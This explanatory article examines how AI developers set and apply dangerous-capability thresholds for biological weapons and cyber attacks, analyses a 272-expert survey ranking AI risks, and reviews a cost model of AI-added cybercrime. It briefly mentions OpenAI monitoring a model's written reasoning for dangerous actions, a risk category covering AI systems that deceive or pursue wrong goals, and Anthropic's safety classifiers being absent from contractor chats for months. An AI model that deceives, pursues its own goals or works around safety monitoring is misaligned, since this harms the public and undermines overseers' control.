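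OpenAI followed in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It too said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the step a precaution.

Applying safeguards before a model is proven dangerous makes sense when one possible mistake is much more harmful than the other. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%. Someone who demanded proof would wait until the chance was far higher. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how unlikely a danger must be before the company considers it ruled out, so two careful people could apply the same wording and reach opposite decisions.

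The choice of standard also changes the incentive to test. A company that needs safeguards only once it has shown danger can avoid them by testing less, but if it must first rule danger out, it needs good tests to justify dropping them.

A company can lose the ability to rule out a dangerous capability because its model has improved or because its tests have become too easy. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The same can happen in biology once models get nearly full marks on the written tests. If a company then says again that it cannot rule out the danger, readers learn little about how dangerous the new model is.

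### How Mythos 5 could help weapon makers without crossing the line

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to help with known weapons but as still below the threshold for novel ones. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, which is higher than its rating of "very low but not negligible" for known weapons.

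The ratings make more sense as estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic had classifiers and other protections against known weapons, but for novel weapons it listed only continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. It also expected a novel weapon to do far more damage. A model can therefore pose less risk in a category where it has crossed a threshold than in one where it has not.

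In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but in the system card it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These statements are compatible because of how Anthropic now defines the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the earlier definition required only that a model could "significantly help" such groups. Since 26 May 2026, the model has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Under this definition, it must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities to design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise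 need.

A team that already has such a specialist might need three years to develop a weapon. A model that cuts this to one year gives the team significant uplift. But if a similar team without a specialist still fails when it uses the model, the model has not replaced the specialist and stays below the threshold, even though the first team is a serious danger.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Anthropic said it changed the definition to more closely track the threat it is concerned about. The timing gives reason for suspicion, since the new definition took effect only weeks before the company had to apply it to Mythos 5.

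The old definition might have given the same answer, though. Anthropic made the requirement for help stricter and the one for severity looser. In February the threshold covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and it now includes weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's. Mythos 5 might have met the old requirement for help but not the old one for severity.

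The decision also made less practical difference because Anthropic added some protection without declaring the threshold crossed. Its policy requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses if a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with additional safeguards. It said in its launch post that it added them because the model's abilities in research biology and cyber security posed "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors".

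Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers were missing from conversations with its contractors for eleven months from May 2025, when the company introduced them. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, which limits the danger. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's second such report, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. After disclosing the gap, the company raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low".

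### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous actions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI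 also slowed the model's release.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, less than a month after saying it could not rule out the danger, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

It is easier to show that a model is dangerous in cyber security than in biology. Testers can run a model against real software, with permission, and see whether it finds and exploits a flaw. If it does this without help in many well-protected systems, it meets OpenAI's definition, although assessors still have to decide how many systems count as "many". An equivalent test in biology would mean letting novices make a weapon. Assessors there have to rely on written plans, harmless substitutes and expert opinion, so they may never be able to conclude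 more than that they cannot rule out the danger.

The thresholds also differ in the kind of test they require. OpenAI's Critical level in cyber security concerns what a model does by itself, which developers can test without human participants. Its High level in biology concerns what a novice can do with the model, which takes a trial with novices. A developer can repeat the first kind of test within days of finishing a new model, whereas Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks. OpenAI described its precautions in the two domains in almost identical words, but it could replace the cyber precaution with evidence much sooner.

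OpenAI had also said less about what it would do at the Critical level than at the High level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 policy, noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI therefore had to settle many of the details while already developing the model.

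Restricting a cyber model also limits what defenders can do with it. OpenAI argues that defenders should be able to use such models before attackers do, which is a reason to give vetted defenders more access than the public. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Classifiers can also block questions from biologists who study dangerous diseases, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers.

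### No cyber threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic has never had a working threshold for cyber attacks. In the 2025 version of its policy, it described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a possible serious risk, but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the category in its February 2026 rewrite without settling either question. The July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as its latest in November, covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyber attacks.

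Anthropic still considers its models capable of harm in cyber security, although its August report has no chapter or rating for cyber attacks. The commentary on the report finds that cyber attacks account for more of the changes in the document than anything else. Anthropic tests the cyber abilities of new models and sets safeguards by comparing one model with another. For example, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was less capable than they were and far less capable than Mythos 5.

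These comparisons work well for deciding that one model needs more protection than another, but they don't settle how much protection the weakest dangerous model should have. If Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on every model at once, the models would still rank in the same order by level of protection, and nobody could point to a written commitment that Anthropic had broken. OpenAI's thresholds are vague too, but outsiders could look up the definition of "Critical" when OpenAI announced that it could not rule that level out.

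Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for offensive cyber operations. The company says it focuses the policy on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and deals with other harms elsewhere. A cyber attack that costs a few billion dollars might not qualify. But Anthropic (2026), a proposal for regulating frontier developers, would require companies by law to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations.

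### Compared with what?

Uplift depends on the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from its model with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

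Meta compares its models with those people can already download. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested a programming model against three other open models. Its model solved 10 of the 40 cyber security exercises in Cybench, and the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk. This reasoning is sound within limits, because withholding a model achieves little if equally capable ones are already available.

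How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 15% could do it with today's open models, and 16% could do it with the new model. The new model more than triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but adds only one percentage point compared with today's open models.

When the baseline is the set of models already on the market, a large increase in risk can also go unnoticed because it happens in small steps. If each of ten successive models raises the success rate by 10% over the previous one, each developer can call its own contribution minor, but the rate ends up 2.6 times as high. A company can also raise its own baseline if it compares its new models with its older ones. One of the three models in Meta's comparison was Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick.

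A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes harder to test. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and trial participants can't forget what they have already learned from chatbots. Even with AI tools blocked, Active Site's control group could use the websites and videos of 2025. A trial therefore can't measure the effect of everything since 2021, so experts have to estimate it.

Anthropic's policy combines the two approaches. The company reports both the risk if every developer behaved as it does and the risk its own models add. If the total risk is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

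### Experts chosen by the company they assess

In ordinary cases, Anthropic's own specialists write the Risk Report. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the model is safe enough. The board and the trust receive the report afterwards.

Outside experts contribute to these assessments, but the developer usually hires them. A testing firm has a reason not to upset its customers, even if each of its specialists is honest. The developer also decides which experts to ask, how long they get and which of their findings to publish. Assessing a model without the developer's involvement would be hard, because only the developer can provide the model with its safeguards switched off.

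Anthropic has rules to limit conflicts of interest among the people who review its Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies. These rules are stricter than any that apply to the specialists who produce the evidence. Reviewers see nearly everything in the report and publish their own comments.

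However, a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Crossing the threshold for novel biological weapons would not by itself make a review compulsory, although the trust can ask for one.

An outside reviewer with access to non-public material can publicly disagree with a developer's risk assessment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR had seen material that the public had not. Its review did not cover the sections on weapons, so it is not evidence that those were wrong.

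### Secret grading rules and missing numbers

SaferAI scored the written policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores reflect SaferAI's view of what a policy should contain, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Several policies have changed since.

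The missing figure matters because words such as "low" cover a wide range. If "very low" meant a 0.01% yearly chance of an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, the average in Righetti's model, the expected harm would be 250 deaths a year. If it meant 1%, it would be 25,000 deaths a year. Readers of a Risk Report can't tell which is closer to what the company means. British intelligence analysts, by contrast, publish the probabilities behind their phrases.

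The companies can fairly reply that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. The Frontier Model Forum considers thresholds stated as levels of risk the most direct kind, but hard to apply reliably. Anterola and colleagues, who want common numerical limits, found the evidence in biology too limited to set one. Still, a company can state how much risk is too much without being able to measure the risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can't examine a limit set this way.

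Vague adjectives have a similar effect on the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, admits that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning and that each company has to use its own judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also complains that OpenAI does not fix in advance which tests it will run or how sure it has to be. Anthropic defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that AI is changing too fast to specify the tests ahead of time. The benchmarks that SaferAI used for its cyber models were out of date within months, which supports that argument.

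Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve. A detailed marking scheme for a plan to make a biological weapon would also work as a checklist for making one, so Anthropic has good reason not to publish it. But Anthropic also allows itself to remove trade secrets and anything covered by contracts, and readers can't always tell why a passage was removed. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose that a redaction exists each time it makes one, and aim to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if the public version is misleading.

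Much of the information outsiders need would not help an attacker. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests under which developers describe how they graded a test, how people scored on it and what result would have changed their conclusion. A developer could publish the number of participants in an uplift trial, who marked the participants' plans and the pass mark set beforehand, without revealing any of the questions.

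## A survey of 272 experts that ranked 24 AI risks

AI developers assess each domain separately, so readers of their system cards cannot tell whether cyber attacks are a bigger worry than fraud or disinformation. In late 2025, the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a single scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

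The 24 risks come from a catalogue in which MIT researchers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Three are forms of deliberate misuse: "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm"; fraud and scams; and disinformation, surveillance and influence. The others range from toxic content to environmental damage.

### Who the experts were

To qualify, people needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people, drawn from their own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, which probably attract people who already worry about AI. Nearly half of the panel worked at universities, nine people worked at frontier AI companies and 12 worked in government.

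Panellists declared their own expertise and estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew. On average, each claimed expertise in more than eight risks. The number of people claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency. For the category that combined weapons and cyber attacks, it was 84, or 31% of the panel. They did not have to say which part of that category they understood, so a network security specialist could estimate the severity of biological attacks.

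The Delphi study held rounds in September, October and November 2025, and a language model summarised the panellists' comments for the later rounds. The forms for those rounds were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The last round took place five months before Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, so the panel's view of cyber attacks may be out of date.

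### One hundred points over five levels

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

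MIT FutureTech defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to privacy or democracy. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, could mean 1 to 99 deaths. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the kind that reached the highest level.

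That instruction makes the top level easier to reach. If each of the ten kinds of harm had an independent 2% chance of becoming catastrophic, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did.

The researchers then numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated an average, which they call expected severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic:

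(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Experts with very different beliefs can arrive at the same score. The second and third rows below are hypothetical.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech's example | 20 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 2.55 |
| Expects moderate harm | 0 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |
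| Expects very little harm or a disaster | 60 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 2.55 |

The third expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 35%, and the second puts it at zero. MIT FutureTech also charts the chance of substantial or worse harm, but the second expert's estimate would be higher than the third's on that measure (55% compared with 40%).

Expected severity hides the difference, and is a poor substitute for expected harm, because it counts every step between levels equally. Moving a point from negligible to minor harm raises the score as much as moving one from severe to catastrophic, although each level of financial loss is roughly a hundred times larger than the one below. If all the harm in MIT FutureTech's example were financial, the five points on catastrophe would account for at least three quarters of the expected loss, but they contribute only a tenth of the score.

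### Where misuse came in the ranking

The table compares the three forms of misuse with "dangerous capabilities", a category for AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking. Saeri and colleagues show most of their severity results only in charts. The limits for disinformation and fraud follow from neither being among the five most severe risks or the five that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

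| Risk | Experts who claimed to know it | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Same, with mitigations | Named as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5% to 10% | 22.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 93 | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5% to 10% | 21.6% or less |

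The top five risks scored so closely that their order means very little. Weapons and cyber attacks, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers all scored 3.49, followed by the concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8%, compared with 21.0% for weapons and cyber attacks, even though the two scored almost the same.

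The 95% confidence interval for that 21.0% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, but individual answers varied far more. An interval this wide from 84 people implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, many people must have answered well below the average and a few far above it. For example, if four fifths of a panel said 8% and one fifth said 73%, the mean would be 21% and the median only 8%. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe. They have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

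The charts are also easy to misread. Experts spread their points over all the levels, so a figure of 21% for catastrophe is the average share of their points that they put on it, not the percentage of experts who expect one. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the charts, however, describes one set of bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic".

The estimate for weapons and cyber attacks fell from 21% to 12% when the experts assumed mitigations, but it is unclear which mitigations they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular policy or budget, and they accept that the experts may have imagined different mitigations. One expert on cyber attacks imagined that attackers and defenders would both have capable AI, so huge attacks would still succeed but victims would recover faster. The estimates for the most dangerous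 risks fell the most, but that may only be because they started higher.

### Concerns outside the experts' own fields

All 272 panellists answered one question about the full list of 24 risks, which asked them to pick the three that concerned them most. The risk of weapons and cyber attacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the panel. That is about twice the 12.5% expected if people had picked at random, although nearly three quarters of the panel did not pick it.

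Of the 272 experts, 188 had not declared expertise in weapons or cyber attacks. Their answers show what worries people who work on AI risk, but are weaker evidence of how dangerous these attacks are. The rankings by concern and by severity can also differ greatly. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth for concern and 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more prominent than they should, or that people care about harms the severity scale misses.

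The severity ranking mostly avoids this problem, but different people rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. If so, the ranking partly reflects how worried each group of specialists is. Environmental harm, for example, has the same estimated 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations as weapons and cyber attacks, but at most 34 people rated it. Comparing two risks using only the answers of people who rated both would be fairer.

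### Malware and pathogens in one category

The study cannot show whether cyber attacks or biological weapons are the greater risk, because it puts them in the same category, along with autonomous, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts' comments suggest that the 21% may be almost entirely about cyber attacks. The researchers published five comments for this category, of which four discuss only cyber attacks and the fifth mentions biological and chemical tools in passing.

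How the researchers grouped the risks also affects the order. They combined several very different weapons into one risk but divided misleading information into three: false information, disinformation, and the loss of a shared sense of reality. Disinformation was a top concern for 22.1% of the panel and the loss of shared reality for 21.6%. If the two had been one risk, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel would have named it, which might have ranked it above weapons and cyber attacks.

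Splitting weapons and cyber attacks into separate risks could have had the opposite effect. Suppose 18% of the panel had named cyber attacks and 12% had named biological and other weapons, with a few naming both. Neither risk would have made the top five, even though nobody's opinion about the danger had changed.

Some categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues distinguish weapons and cyber attacks, which require a person to use AI as a weapon, from dangerous capabilities, which can also cause harm by accident or because an AI system pursues the wrong goals. But they say that an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding the 21.0% and 21.5% would therefore count some disasters twice.

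The overlap matters even more for the headline finding about 18 risks. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the experts were thinking of the same few disasters each time, that chance could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing a combined probability from their results, because they did not ask the experts for one and the catastrophes are probably linked. They also describe 10% as a reference point rather than an objective threshold, since small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it.

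### Why 21% is so far from 0.3%

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, biosecurity experts gave a median probability of 0.3% to a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The 21% for weapons and cyber attacks is 70 times as high.

The different time spans explain part of the gap. A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5% over five years, which reduces the difference to a factor of 14. The two figures are also different kinds of average, a median for the epidemic and a mean for weapons and cyber attacks. If the hypothetical panel with a mean of 21% and a median of 8% is used, the medians differ by a factor of about five.

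The definitions of catastrophe differ even more. This study's threshold for deaths was ten times higher than the biosecurity survey's, but financial losses or damage to democracy could also count as catastrophic, and the harm could come from a cyber attack.

The harm did not have to come from a single event either. One expert divided the $100 billion threshold by five years to get $20 billion a year, and wrote that cyber attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. An expert on fraud made the same argument about AI-assisted scams. On this reading, the catastrophe is already happening, and experts should put nearly all their points on the top level. The average for weapons and cyber attacks was only 21%, so many others were probably thinking of a single disaster, or only of the additional harm that AI causes. The mean therefore combines answers from experts who interpreted the question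 differently.

The study also did not ask about uplift, so an attack that criminals would have carried out anyway could count towards the total if they used AI. A panellist who rated another risk asked whether "harm" meant all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. This ambiguity can greatly raise the estimates for cyber attacks, because there are already so many of them. It does not explain why the biosecurity figure is lower, since the biosecurity survey counted every human-caused epidemic, with or without AI.

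Another difficulty was a gap in the financial scale between "severe" and "catastrophic" losses. In pilot tests, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that each year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so anyone who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose a level that was too low or too high. One panellist asked where to put losses in that range.

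The format may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, which would put 20 of them on catastrophe. As one panellist remarked, people also tend to move points in fives and tens, which makes it hard to express a probability like 0.3%. At least one expert did use fractions of a point. But even with mitigations, all 24 risks, including toxic content, had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that the format inflated some very small probabilities.

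The panels also differed. Saeri and colleagues chose AI risk specialists because generalist forecasters would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They concede that their specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters and more worried than other AI experts. They also cite the finding that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The choice of panel can explain only part of the difference, because the 0.3% figure also came from specialists.

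The two estimates are compatible. An expert could accept a 1.5% chance of such an epidemic over five years and still give the whole category 21%, if cyber attacks and other weapons added about 20 percentage points. The study is therefore not evidence that AI specialists consider biological attacks more likely than biosecurity specialists do.

### Comparisons with forecasts and dams

Saeri and colleagues consider their results hard to compare with forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths and forecasters gave it a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of happening by 2030. They say their estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, and cite a question on the website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is only loose agreement, since 2% and 20% are also within a factor of ten. The Metaculus question also requires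 far fewer deaths and a larger financial loss than the survey does.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary for the public, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper cites two sets of American dam safety guidelines for this claim. Those guidelines concern a specific event, the failure of a dam, whereas several years of ordinary fraud could meet this study's definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The panel did not estimate deaths separately from other kinds of harm, so a 10% chance of catastrophe does not necessarily mean a 10% chance of a million deaths, which would certainly be intolerable.

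Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad because each panellist already had so many ratings to make. They suggest that later studies look more closely at differences within the highest-priority risks. For weapons and cyber attacks, a later study could start by asking the same 84 people for separate estimates about cyber attacks and biological weapons.

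## Putting cyber and biological harm in one unit

Separate estimates for cyber attacks and biological weapons would still be hard to compare, because cyber attacks mostly cost money and biological attacks mostly kill people. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to solve this problem by translating AI companies' thresholds in both fields into expected harm, with the aim of setting a common minimum standard that outsiders could check. For cyber attacks, they estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. For biology, they concluded that the evidence could not support a figure.

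### What cybercrime costs already

The cyber calculation starts from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose another $200 billion, including repair costs, and extra spending on defence comes to $100 billion. The paper scales up the losses to the whole world from an American survey of individuals and a British government survey of businesses. These figures include online fraud as well as hacking, but leave out harms that are hard to measure, such as stolen trade secrets, interrupted business and deaths when an attack disrupts a hospital.

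Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, although the same report's outline has a range of $200 billion to $550 billion.

The total is uncertain partly because many victims never report the crime. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, so the worldwide total is about $630 billion if victims report a tenth of their losses and about $70 billion if they report nine tenths.

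### Ten kinds of attack

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those attempts would succeed. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and a loss of $10,000 per success. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of these succeed:

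80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.3 billion |
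| Ransomware and network takeover, large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft and extortion, large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of advanced attack | $90 billion | 2% to 5% | 0.1% to 1% | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

Only two of these inputs come from outside evidence: the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate, which is how often Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The rest are assumptions, as the authors acknowledge. They also chose the number of attempts, the success rates and the losses without AI to make the ten rows add up to $500 billion, so the match with the total does not support the individual rows.

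Some of the rows look too high. If ransoms make up about a fifth of the damage, as in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the $813 million in recorded payments for 2024 suggests total damage of about $4 billion. Anterola and colleagues assign $55 billion to ransomware against smaller firms alone. Many payments go unrecorded, but probably not enough to explain the gap. In their model, the most serious kind of attack, a national-scale compromise costing $10 billion, succeeds 1.2 times a year. Lukosiute and colleagues give the same figure as a high estimate for WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017.

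The model's test result makes little difference to the total. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because nearly three quarters of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks that the test doesn't cover. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate for taking over a large firm's network by multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They don't resolve this disagreement, but using 8.4% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

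Two other assumptions matter more, one lowering the estimate and the other raising it. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If the attacks that criminals would have made anyway also succeeded that often, the first six rows would add about $164 billion instead of $68 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences cancelled half of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

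### A multiplier for who can use the model

The $67.9 billion figure applies to a model that anyone can use over the internet. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a number for how much of the danger remains.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
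| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers varies because state hackers could pose as a real business more easily than ordinary criminals could. None of the multipliers has a source. Anterola and colleagues present them as targets for audits, which would have to measure how often safeguards fail.

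They compare the results with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The law covers risks that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. By this standard, access for vetted customers is acceptable, but it would not be if the multipliers were a little over three times higher.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, and they treat this as their most reliable result. But if cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, an increase of 0.2% is enough to add $1 billion, so almost any assumption about AI would have led to the same conclusion. As they acknowledge, they are also comparing a yearly total, made up mostly of small crimes, with a legal threshold of $1 billion for a single incident.

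The threshold they propose does not depend on the money. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the simulated attack within a fixed computing limit. They add a statistical condition meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering this requirement, but a single success always satisfies the condition.

### Why there is no figure for biology

For biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, but give no numbers for attempts or casualties. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check such numbers against, whereas estimates for cyber attacks can be checked against records of real incidents.

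They also could not find a test that covers a whole attack, that the best models have not already mastered, and that other organisations have validated. Written tests cover only some stages of an attack. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more, but they are not standardised, so other organisations cannot repeat them.

The structure of the calculation is also uncertain, because experts disagree about which stages offer an attacker more than one realistic route. Multiplying the stages' probabilities assumes one route through each. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36%.

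Righetti faced the same gaps in his bioterrorism model and filled them with expert judgement, so the method can produce an estimate for biology. Anterola and colleagues held biology to a stricter standard than cyber security, where they used their own guesses about extra attempts. They argue that data can correct the cyber guesses later. This is true of the total cost of cybercrime, but less true of AI's share of it. Lukosiute and colleagues think the data are too incomplete for anyone to directly detect a gradual rise caused by AI.

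### From $100,000 to $20 million per death

Converting deaths into money would allow a direct comparison of biological and cyber harm. Governments routinely do this when deciding, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Anterola and colleagues mention this approach but avoid it for biology because people would dispute the dollar value assigned to a death.

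Several definitions of a catastrophe already put deaths and money side by side. Dividing one by the other gives an implied value per death:

| Source | Deaths | Money | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 272 AI experts | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Righetti's main scenario | 12,000 | about $100 billion | about $8 million |
| Forecasters' survey on the laboratory trial | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
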